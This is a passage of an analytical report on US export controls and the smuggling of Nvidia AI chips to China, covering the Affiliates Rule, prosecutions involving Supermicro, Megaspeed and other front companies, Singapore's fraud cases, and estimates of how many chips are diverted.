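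The evidence on surveillance is thinner than the evidence on ownership. According to the Justice Department, as reported in IANS's *US jury convicts Huawei of Iran sanctions violations* (2026), the trial showed that Huawei helped Iranian authorities monitor and censor the internet and supplied cameras that they used to watch protests. The first witness, Parham Baheshti, had worked for an Iranian internet company in 2009. He recalled a meeting where Huawei staff made a pitch "for analyzing the (Iranian) people and their behavior online", as quoted in ABC News' *Racketeering conspiracy trial against Chinese tech giant Huawei begins in New York* (2026). A pitch doesn't show that Huawei supplied a working system, and Huawei could be guilty of fraud and sanctions offences regardless of how Iran used the equipment.

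### Chinese AI firms and their unlisted subsidiaries

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. To stop the company from buying through its affiliates, BIS listed 68 of them by name at the same time, another 46 that August and 38 more a year later. Officials had to find each of these 152 affiliates and agree on its entry.

In October 2019 BIS added to the list 28 Chinese organisations that it linked to the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were public security bodies and eight were companies, including Hikvision, a very large maker of surveillance cameras; SenseTime, which makes facial recognition software; and iFlytek, which specialises in speech recognition. BIS objected to the surveillance that the companies' products made possible, as it later would with NSO. Hikvision said it strongly opposed the decision, and SenseTime called it deeply disappointing.

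SenseTime's entry listed Beijing SenseTime, one company in the group, as an alias. When SenseTime was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong in 2021, it told investors that the restrictions did not apply to group companies legally distinct from Beijing SenseTime.

The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that listed surveillance firms were using this gap in the rules. Senior SenseTime employees told the newspaper that the company had used intermediaries to buy American components it could not buy itself. The newspaper also reported that other firms had bought chips through subsidiaries in China and that iFlytek had rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips. SenseTime said it complied with domestic and foreign trade law. The report relied on unnamed employees, who were well placed to know but whom outsiders cannot question, and it did not lead to a public BIS finding against SenseTime.

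SenseTime's answer and the employees' account are less contradictory than they seem. An unlisted subsidiary could lawfully buy many American goods for its own use. It broke the rules if it passed them to the listed company or ordered them on that company's behalf. Lawful and unlawful purchases look identical from outside because the invoice and delivery address can be the same. To tell them apart, an exporter would have to know which staff used the equipment and for whose projects, and a group that shares offices and engineers may not keep a clear record of this.

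BIS has sometimes listed subsidiaries later than their parent companies. In March 2023 it listed five Hikvision subsidiaries in Xinjiang, almost three and a half years after it had listed Hikvision itself. Owners can register a replacement company in days, so a list of names tends to lag behind new registrations.

### How the 50 percent rule counts owners

BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule of September 2025 covered such companies if listed entities owned 50% or more of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) counted direct and indirect holdings and added together those of several listed owners. It also counted shares held by an unlisted company that was itself restricted because of its ownership.

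An invented example shows how this works. Alder is a listed camera maker. Birch, an unlisted company, wants to buy American processors.

| Who owns Birch | How the rule counts it | Is Birch restricted? |
|---|---|---|
| Alder 60%, outside investors 40% | 60% | Yes |
| Alder 30%, another listed firm 25%, outsiders 45% | 30% + 25% = 55% | Yes |
| Cedar 50%, outsiders 50%; Alder owns half of Cedar | Cedar is restricted, so all of its 50% counts | Yes |
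| Two wholly owned subsidiaries of Alder, 30% each; outsiders 40% | Both are restricted: 30% + 30% = 60% | Yes |
| Alder 49%, a friendly investor 11%, outsiders 40% | 49% | No |
| Cedar 100%; Alder owns 49% of Cedar | Cedar is not restricted, so its holding does not count | No |

The rule does not multiply percentages down the chain, so, oddly, a smaller economic share can lead to a restriction when a larger one does not. Alder's economic share of Birch is 25% (50% × 50%) in the third row, where Birch is restricted, and 49% in the last row, where Birch is free to buy.

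Alder gains nothing by dividing its 60% among its own subsidiaries, because the rule adds their stakes together. If it instead sells 11% to an outside investor and the sale is genuine, Birch falls below the threshold, and Alder may still have the largest vote. If the investor is secretly holding the shares for Alder, Alder still owns 60% and the restrictions apply, but the register shows 49% in both cases. The share transfer that prosecutors described at Skycom shows that a change of registered owner can mean very little.

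BIS anticipated some of this. JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* describes a new red flag, number 29, for exporters who know that a customer has a listed owner but cannot determine the size of its stake. They would have to get a licence before shipping. This puts secretive buyers at a disadvantage, and it improves on asking exporters to investigate and letting them proceed if they find nothing. But it helps only when the exporter knows that a listed owner exists, which a well-made front company conceals.

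The Treasury had long applied a similar 50% test to companies owned by people under financial sanctions. Baker McKenzie's *BIS issues one year suspension of new affiliates rule* explains that BIS's version was stricter in one respect, because a company with several listed owners would take on the most restrictive terms that applied to any of them. If the other listed firm in the second row of the table faced a presumption of denial for everything and Alder faced case-by-case review, Birch would face the presumption of denial, even though the other firm owns only a quarter of it.

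The rule also extends a listing only to companies that the listed company owns. If SenseTime was right that its entry covered only Beijing SenseTime, the rule would apply to companies that Beijing SenseTime half owned, but not to its parent or the sister companies that the parent held separately. Officials would still need to list the right company in the group. The rule also would not have covered the intermediary for the filters in Syria, which was an independent distributor with a German parent.

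The Affiliates Rule matters less for advanced AI chips, because sales to any company with an ultimate parent in China already need a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule on rented computing uses a similar test. The Affiliates Rule would matter more for the ordinary processors, storage and components that a listed camera maker needs, which an unlisted subsidiary can often buy without a licence.

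### Why the rule is not in force

The Affiliates Rule applied for about six weeks before it was suspended. The Bureau of Industry and Security has extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027, but has not withdrawn the rule, so it will take effect again then unless officials act again.

The extension notice gives no policy reason for the delay, but both governments appear to be holding back controls as part of one bargain. On 9 November China's commerce ministry extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities, also for two months, and said it was carrying out what the two governments had agreed in trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Whether listed firms can buy through their subsidiaries therefore depends partly on tariffs and other trade disputes unrelated to surveillance.

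Kharon, a company that sells data on corporate ownership, stresses that BIS still enforces the rules against shell structures and front companies while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. An exporter still breaks the law if it ships to an unlisted subsidiary knowing the goods are for the listed parent. But BIS now has to prove what the exporter knew, whereas under the Affiliates Rule it could have relied on the shareholding.

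## Criminal cases: AI chips sent to China through front companies

Prosecutors use private messages, bank transfers, false invoices and, in one chip case, security camera footage from a warehouse to prove that a smuggler acted wilfully. This evidence shows the daily work of smuggling in more detail than most other public sources, but much of it is still the prosecution's version of events. Alan Hao Hsu in Texas and Ting-Wei Sun in New York have pleaded guilty, which establishes the main facts of what they did. The other accusations below remain allegations.

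### Front companies inside the United States

In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four men over exports by Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that, according to prosecutors, was never involved in real estate. Two of the men allegedly used it as a front to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand, while lying about the destination. A third allegedly supplied the chips through his electronics company in Alabama.

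Two shipments carrying 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips got through between October 2024 and January 2025. The A100, which dates from 2020, is just above the threshold for needing an export licence. It performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992 (312 × 16), against a threshold of 4,800. Agents stopped the next two shipments, which contained ten supercomputers built around H100 chips and 50 separate H200s. Prosecutors say the group received more than $3.89 million by wire transfer from China.

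A property company ordering supercomputers is close to a textbook red flag. The supplier in Alabama was best placed to notice, but prosecutors say he was part of the scheme. The government had no early chance to review the sale either, because a sale from Alabama to Florida is not an export and needs no licence unless the seller knows that an illegal export will follow. The smugglers themselves filled in the first official form on which the destination mattered.

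The Texas case is bigger and better established. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department announced the pleas in December as part of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million of the scheme's funding came from China.

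Prosecutors charged two other men in the same investigation, the owner of a New York technology company and the head of a Beijing IT firm's Virginia subsidiary. According to the charges, buyers told suppliers that the chips were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented company, and the export papers described the chips as adapters. Agents seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

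Screening the recipient would have done little here, because the exporter classifies its own goods. A chip classified as an adapter appears to need no licence, so officials have much less reason to ask who is getting it.

The department announced the case on the day President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. The new policy would not have helped Hsu, because lying about an export shipment's contents is still a crime.

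The most recent case is in California. On 1 October 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns EarthMade, a technology company in the San Gabriel Valley near Los Angeles. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send more than $300 million of servers to China. He faces three counts.

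An FBI official went further and said that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government". That would be significant if prosecutors can prove it, because smugglers usually sell to companies, leaving the state's role to be inferred. Prosecutors do not need to prove it to convict him, since the exports required a licence whoever the buyer was.

### How Supermicro's servers allegedly reached China

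In the Florida and Texas cases, outsiders lied to suppliers or customs, but in the largest American case, prosecutors say a senior executive helped deceive his own company.

Super Micro Computer, usually called Supermicro, is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The March 2026 indictment calls it only "the U.S. Manufacturer". The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* identifies the defendants as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on the board and was senior vice president for business development; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". They describe the scheme as follows:

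1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use.
2. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region.
3. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China.
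4. To get the orders approved, the defendants and Company-1's executives gave Supermicro false records that showed Company-1 as the end user.

Supermicro's compliance team did ask who would use the servers. But compliance teams usually rely on sales staff to know the customer, and here the man vouching for the customer, Company-1, was a co-founder of Supermicro, so staff who doubted Company-1 would have had to doubt him too.

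*Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the indictment covers Nvidia's B200, H100 and H200 chips.

Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of goods from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025, and news reports often give that figure as the size of the smuggling case. The US Department of Justice specifically says that at least $510 million worth went to China, but this covers only American-assembled servers that left between late April and mid-May 2025. The real total is between the two figures and probably well above $510 million, since a two-year scheme is unlikely to have made all its deliveries in about three weeks.

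At an assumed $350,000 per eight-chip server, $510 million would buy about 1,460 servers, or nearly 11,700 chips. The figure an FBI official gave in the same announcement, "hundreds of servers", therefore seems low.

Those three weeks account for a fifth of everything Company-1 bought. The company may have been rushing to get ahead of the Biden administration's worldwide licensing rule for AI chips, which was due to take effect on 15 May 2025 and would have made exports to Southeast Asia harder. The Trump administration did not announce that it was dropping the rule until two days before that date.

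### Dummy servers for the auditors

In August 2025 Supermicro audited Company-1's stock. The real servers had already gone to China, so the defendants allegedly set out non-working replicas. Prosecutors say they staged thousands of these during the scheme.

To prepare some of the same replicas for Commerce Department inspectors, Sun and another broker then allegedly unpacked them in a rented warehouse, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them in Supermicro's boxes. The warehouse's cameras filmed them doing this. The US Department of Justice describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether it worked.

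A sticker is poor evidence that a server is real, because an empty casing with the right label can pass a visual check. Turning the server on is a better test, since a working server can report its serial number and the chips inside it. Relying on paperwork had the same weakness in the Blue Coat case, where the documents listed Iraq while the devices were sending messages from Syria. Those messages would have been better evidence than the documents if anyone had checked them.

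Storing the servers in a warehouse should also have prompted questions. AI servers lose value quickly as newer chips come out, so a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them normally wants to start using them soon. Storage can be innocent, since data centres are often finished late, but an auditor who accepts that explanation still needs to see the building site, the power contract or some other sign that the servers will have somewhere to run.

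### Sun's plea and the December indictment

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists four counts: conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The March indictment contained only the first three. The obstruction count may relate to the replicas prepared for federal inspectors.

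Sun's guilty plea makes it hard to argue that there was no scheme, but it does not prove the case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and has left Supermicro's board. Sun will not be sentenced until September 2027, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). If he testifies before then, Liaw's lawyers can say that Sun is hoping for leniency.

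On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says that the defendants diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, and its customers. The new defendant is Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen. Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026) reports that he allegedly paid for servers for Megaspeed and helped arrange their shipment to China, and that the recipients included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

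The attorney general alleged that Shao also used companies he controlled to hide that his orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China, according to Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026). If so, the front companies concealed another intermediary. A supplier that saw through them would have found Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore and an ordinary buyer of AI servers, and would have had to investigate further to find the customers in China.

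Together, the three conspiracy charges carry up to 30 years in prison. Liaw is awaiting trial, and the department describes Chang and Shao as fugitives. Neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia is among the defendants, who are all individuals. *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the new filing does not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing.

### What Nvidia knew about Megaspeed

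Nvidia reviewed Megaspeed before accepting it as a customer. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told a congressional inquiry that the review found no "red flags", although Megaspeed had no revenue and its ownership was unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026).

The buyer's lack of revenue is easier to defend than its unclear ownership. A new cloud company has to buy chips before it can rent them out, so many honest ones have no income when they place their first big order. But under the ultimate-parent rule, a seller that cannot tell who owns a buyer cannot tell whether the sale needs a licence, so Nvidia's reviewers should have stopped to ask who owned the company.

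Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in 2025 over compliance concerns. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House committee leaders on 1 December 2026 that he had learned of the block "quite a bit later". But Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified under oath the next day that he had told Huang "right away" and that Huang had accepted the decision, according to the transcript described in Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). Huang had named Teter as the executive with whom "the buck stops" on export compliance, according to a committee chairman quoted in Stanciuc's *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (2026).

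The contradiction is embarrassing for Huang but less important for Nvidia's legal position than it looks. American law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn through their work, so Teter's knowledge may count as Nvidia's whether or not he passed it on. The order of events matters more. Nvidia has a serious problem if it had strong reason to suspect diversion and kept selling, but if it cut Megaspeed off as soon as its suspicions became serious, it did roughly what the red-flag guidance asks.

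Nvidia's public statements about chip smuggling have changed considerably. In May 2025, when prosecutors say the last of the $510 million in servers went to China, Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In November 2026 the company still said that the claims about Megaspeed had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). In his Senate testimony on 3 December, Huang acknowledged the smuggling but denied that the company had known about it.

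These positions can be consistent, because a company can drop a customer as a precaution without believing the claims against it. But "debunked" was a strong word for claims about a buyer that Nvidia had stopped supplying.

Huang resigned in November after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, who is not related to him. He has since returned to the job. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that he broke the law, Scribner reports. The department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness.

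### Megaspeed's defence

Megaspeed denies breaking export rules. In its fullest response, on 23 December 2025, it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all carried out inspections or reviews over six months, and that these had "confirmed" there was no evidence of illicit transfers. In mid-November 2026, three weeks before the new indictment, it repeated that its business was lawful and said it had hired outside lawyers to look into the media reports (Constantin, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*).

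The inspections deserve some weight because three separate organisations took part. But an inspector normally compares the servers at a site with the seller's records of what that customer bought. If Shao ordered servers for Megaspeed through his own companies, as prosecutors allege, Megaspeed's name would not have been on those orders. Inspectors could have found every server Megaspeed bought under its own name and still missed the others.

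The dummy servers are another reason for caution, because counting labelled boxes may prove little. Malaysia has since begun checking whether Megaspeed's local unit shipped on the chips it imported.

### Why Singapore charged fraud

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so sending a restricted American chip to China is not in itself a crime under Singaporean law, but lying to a supplier to get the chip can be. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud by false representation in a case involving servers that the government valued at about $390 million. Prosecutors allege that the men misled the suppliers, which included Dell and Supermicro, about where the servers would end up.

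By July 2026 Singapore had charged four people and four companies with offences of this kind, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Each offence carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as the most serious American export charge.

Police and customs also began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025. The companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia without putting them on the local market. Police were examining whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the declarations in Singapore. Most of the evidence was abroad because the supplier was in the United States and the goods were in Malaysia or beyond.

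Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says that Supermicro "provided limited cooperation" and that Singapore's police raised this with the American authorities in July 2025, then repeatedly from September. The ministry says the help it has received is still limited. Supermicro said in August 2026 that it was working with investigators, which seems at odds with the ministry's account, though the company may have meant American investigators. Supermicro is not a defendant in the New York case. It said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme, but that statement does not cover Liaw, who was a senior leader when the servers left.

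American officials may have had a good reason not to share evidence with Singapore, because doing so could have alerted one of Supermicro's founders. The attorney general said in December 2026 that the Justice Department had been investigating the case for over a year, so it was preparing secret charges against him for much of the time that Singapore was asking about the company.

Singapore impounded Alice Huang's passport on 24 June 2025, the day BIS inspected Megaspeed with her present. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to charge her over the declarations. Instead, they gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information that played down her role, and barred her from returning to Singapore. She left on 26 February. The United States indicted Liaw, Chang and Sun in March. Six other people remain under investigation over Megaspeed,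 and none of them has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

The fraud charge also requires that somebody was deceived. That is straightforward to show if a buyer lied to a manufacturer that believed it, but harder if the manufacturer's own executives knew the destination, as prosecutors in New York allege Liaw and Chang did. A defendant in Singapore could argue that Supermicro was not deceived. The prosecution's best reply would be that Supermicro's compliance team was deceived, and that the lies were meant to obtain the team's approval.

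### The cases compared

The values in the table measure different things. Some are purchases, some are exports, and the Florida figure is money received.

| Case | Front company and claimed end user | Route | Value | How it came apart | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Janford Realtor; false destinations | US, then Malaysia and Thailand, to China | $3.89 million received from China | Agents stopped two of four shipments | Four men charged in November 2025 |
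| Texas | Hao Global; papers hid the recipient | Exported from the US under false descriptions | At least $160 million exported or attempted | Agents seized over $50 million in chips and cash across the investigation | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025; two others charged |
| Supermicro and Megaspeed | Company-1, named as end user; Shao's companies | US to Taiwan, then Southeast Asia, to China | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million diverted | Cameras filmed the dummy servers; investigators obtained encrypted messages | Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026; Liaw denies the charges; Chang and Shao are fugitives |
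| EarthMade | Lui's own company; false paperwork | US, then third countries, to China | Over $300 million | FBI investigation | Lui arrested and charged in October 2026 |
| Singapore | Local companies that bought servers | Singapore to Malaysia, then possibly elsewhere | About $390 million in the first case | Police and customs inquiry | Four people and four companies charged by July 2026 |

In these cases, a buyer with a clean record bought the chips from a supplier that was allowed to sell to that buyer, and lied about what would happen to them next. The smugglers rarely had to steal chips or bribe customs officers. The chips were legally owned for most of the journey and became contraband on the last leg.

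Screening buyers' names against lists of restricted parties was unlikely to detect these front companies. Janford and Hao Global, for example, were American companies, and there was no reason to list them before they were caught.

The controls that came after screening failed in different ways. In the Texas case, the exporters described the chips as something else on the export declaration. Supermicro's own people allegedly defeated its internal approval process and an audit. Nvidia noticed missing information when it reviewed Megaspeed but let the customer through anyway. A licence requirement would have involved a government official in the Supermicro case before the servers left, but sales to countries such as Malaysia or Thailand usually needed no licence until November 2026.

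Money was harder to disguise than goods because the end user has to pay. In Florida and Texas, prosecutors traced large transfers from China to small American companies. A bank that knew its customer as an estate agent could have asked why the business was receiving millions of dollars from China. Larger operations can make the source of the money harder to trace by paying through companies in a third country, so that the payment appears to come from the same place as the order.

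### Why the smugglers in court may be unusual

Prosecutors can only charge the people they find, and some schemes are much easier to find than others. Suppose each person in a smuggling ring has a 2% chance of exposing it in a given year, by talking, losing a phone or angering a colleague. A ring of 30 people then has a 45% chance of exposure that year (1 − 0.98³⁰), compared with about 10% for a ring of five. If rings of both sizes were equally common, the larger ones would end up in court more than four times as often.

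The real bias could be weaker than that, because a large ring can conceal itself better. Few small smugglers have thousands of replica servers or help from a co-founder of the manufacturer. But the court record probably still exaggerates the share of the trade that runs through large schemes with many participants, like the one alleged at Supermicro.

Criminal cases are also more likely to involve schemes in which someone can be arrested. Hsu, Lui and Liaw live in the United States, and agents arrested Sun in California. Chang and Shao live elsewhere and remain free. A ring that buys its servers from a local distributor in Southeast Asia, and whose members never visit the United States, may be as large as any of these without anyone ever being charged. American prosecutors would also have less reason to announce such a case, since suspects abroad could learn from an indictment which countries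 to avoid.

Prosecutors, too, prefer cases that involve clear lies. A jury can easily understand why a man was putting serial numbers on an empty box. It is much harder to prosecute a cloud company that runs a real data centre in Malaysia, keeps most of its servers there and quietly sends a few racks to China each month. The company can show an inspector power contracts, paying customers and working machines, and the missing servers could be out for repair.

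Finally, the cases are old for this trade. Most of the conduct took place in 2024 and 2025, before the 2026 rule changes. Smugglers have also had time to read the indictments and learn, for example, that ceiling cameras can expose the use of dummy servers.

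## Estimates of how many AI chips are diverted

The chip prosecutions cover a few billion dollars of servers at most. To estimate how much more reaches China undetected, researchers must rely on indirect evidence such as advertisements, customs records, prices and the computing power that Chinese companies use.

Counting chips can mislead, because some are far more powerful than others. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with that of Nvidia's H100. An A100 counts as about 0.3, an H200 as 1 and a B200 as about 2.5. The H20, which Nvidia designed to be legal for China, counts as 0.15, although its memory makes it much better at running trained models than that figure suggests.

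### Counting sellers

The best-known estimate for 2024 comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China that year, with a median estimate of 140,000. Grunewald and Fist modelled two smuggling routes and broke each into factors, such as the number of vendors and how many chips each sold. They used press reports to set a plausible range for each factor, then ran a simulation to combine the ranges into a distribution of possible totals.

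Estimates range widely because they multiply uncertain figures. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, largely follows CNAS in assuming 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the two low figures gives under 8,000 chips, while multiplying the two high ones gives 1.8 million.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual chips. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per individual chip listing. If every listing had the average stock, the total would be about 98,000 chips (57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400). This is weak evidence of volume, because some listings are probably fake and different sellers may be advertising the same stock.

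In October 2023, the same researchers published a guess that hundreds of restricted chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year (CNAS, 2023). They gave even odds that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 in 2024. Their later median estimate for 2024 was 11 times that number.

### Trade records and electricity

Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The two figures should roughly match, and smuggling would explain the gap well. A smuggler needs to hide the destination from Malaysian officials but has less reason to lie to Chinese ones, because China does not ban the sale of these chips.

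If each eight-chip server cost $350,000, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 73,000 chips. But customs offices often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they go first, so servers shipped lawfully through Hong Kong could account for some of the gap.

Rising shipments are harder to interpret. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, 366% more than a year earlier, and Tom's Hardware could not tell whether they were going into new Malaysian data centres or being re-exported. Companies were also buying early, before the American licensing rule due to take effect that May.

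C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips that documents mention explicitly. It found 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, and 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought over about six months. Its total is less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

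Researchers can also check whether a buyer's country has enough data centre power to run the servers. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that a Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case. Those servers would need more than 100 megawatts, and all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred. This is good evidence that many of the servers were not running in Thailand, but it doesn't show where they went.

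### Resale prices

If few smuggled chips were getting through, buyers would have to pay far more than the normal price. Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 smuggled chips cost little more than chips sold legally in the United States and arrived within weeks. Epoch AI puts the resale price higher, at 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges.

Three large orders in Epoch AI's data help to explain the difference. All involved chips in the H100's class.

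| Order | Resale value | Resale price per chip | Reported cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 chips | $120 million | $50,000 | Not given |
| About 2,000 chips | $103 million | About $51,500 | About $25,000 |
| 4,800 chips | $230 million | About $47,900 | $37,500 |

The resale prices are similar but the costs differ more, so the markup depends mostly on what the smuggler paid. The second order brought in $53 million more than the chips cost, about as much as BIS's export enforcement budget for 2024.

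These prices suggest that restricted chips were available in quantity to buyers who could pay. They can't be used to work out how many chips were smuggled, because prices also depend on demand. For example, demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025. A lower price that August could have meant fewer buyers rather than more smuggling.

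### Working back from use

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article in a newsletter on China and technology, adds up the chips available to Chinese companies from every source. The next day ChinaTalk published a second article that started from what those companies do with them:

1. Chatbots, business software, video generation and other services need about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously.
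2. If chips assigned to this work are busy 55% of the time, China needs about 431,000 of them.
3. Training adds 128,000, for a total of about 558,000.
4. If only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, the whole stock is about 2.8 million.

The first article had reached the same total, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the 20% used in the last step is based on conversations and a commonly proposed range. The stock would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

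The method is therefore close to useless for measuring smuggling. The first article attributes about 2.4 million H100-equivalents to lawful imports, Chinese production and chips rented abroad. Subtracting these from the estimated total leaves 3.2 million smuggled H100-equivalents if utilization is 10%, 0.4 million if it is 20%, and minus 0.5 million if it is 30%.

Other signs of use can show that restricted chips are involved, but not how many. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, though a company could have trained such a model on rented chips outside China.

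### The estimates in one unit

Epoch AI converted the main estimates to H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Period | Median, chips | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |
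| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1,593,000 |

The estimates differ less in number of chips than in H100-equivalents, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the 2025 chips were Blackwells. ChinaTalk's cumulative figure also counts each of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as one H100, whereas Epoch AI treats about a third of them as A100s. Doing the same would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000 H100-equivalents.

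When people repeat these estimates, it can also become unclear whether the figures count chips or H100-equivalents. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. That is consistent with Epoch AI's count of chips, but also with ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 378,000 chips.

The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, Epoch AI modelled the resale market in much the same way as CNAS, and all three rely on many of the same newspaper investigations.

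### How the detection rate changes the total

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways, from chips leaving lawful supply chains and from sales inside China, and combined the results. The first estimate starts with indictments and press reports covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 of the H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000.

A simplified version of the calculation goes as follows:

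1. Prosecutors say that most of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers went to China. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of them, and the midpoint is 106,000.
2. The Megaspeed chips are ones that Nvidia could not find in an audit, and they may never have gone to China. Counting half of them adds 55,500.
3. The smaller cases add about 30,000, for a total of roughly 191,000.
4. Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of what is alleged is accurate, which leaves 153,000.
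5. It assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about 25% of the smuggling. Dividing by 0.25 gives about 610,000.

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this method. Changing one assumption at a time in the simplified version shows which one affects the estimate most.

| Assumption | Range | Resulting total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of smuggling detected | 80% to 10% | 190,000 to 1.5 million |
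| Missing Megaspeed chips that went to China | None to all | 430,000 to 790,000 |
| Supermicro servers that went to China | Half to all | 500,000 to 730,000 |
| Accuracy of the allegations | 61% to 94% | 470,000 to 720,000 |

The detection rate affects the estimate far more than anything else, and it has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI chose 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion, where it puts detection at 25%, and corporate fraud, where it puts it at 33%. It argues that catching a repeat smuggler also exposes that smuggler's earlier shipments, so detection should be higher than for some other illicit trades. A 25% rate implies that undetected schemes moved three times as much as all known cases combined. That multiple is too high if large schemes are much easier to find than small ones, because the two largest cases make up about 90% of the known volume.

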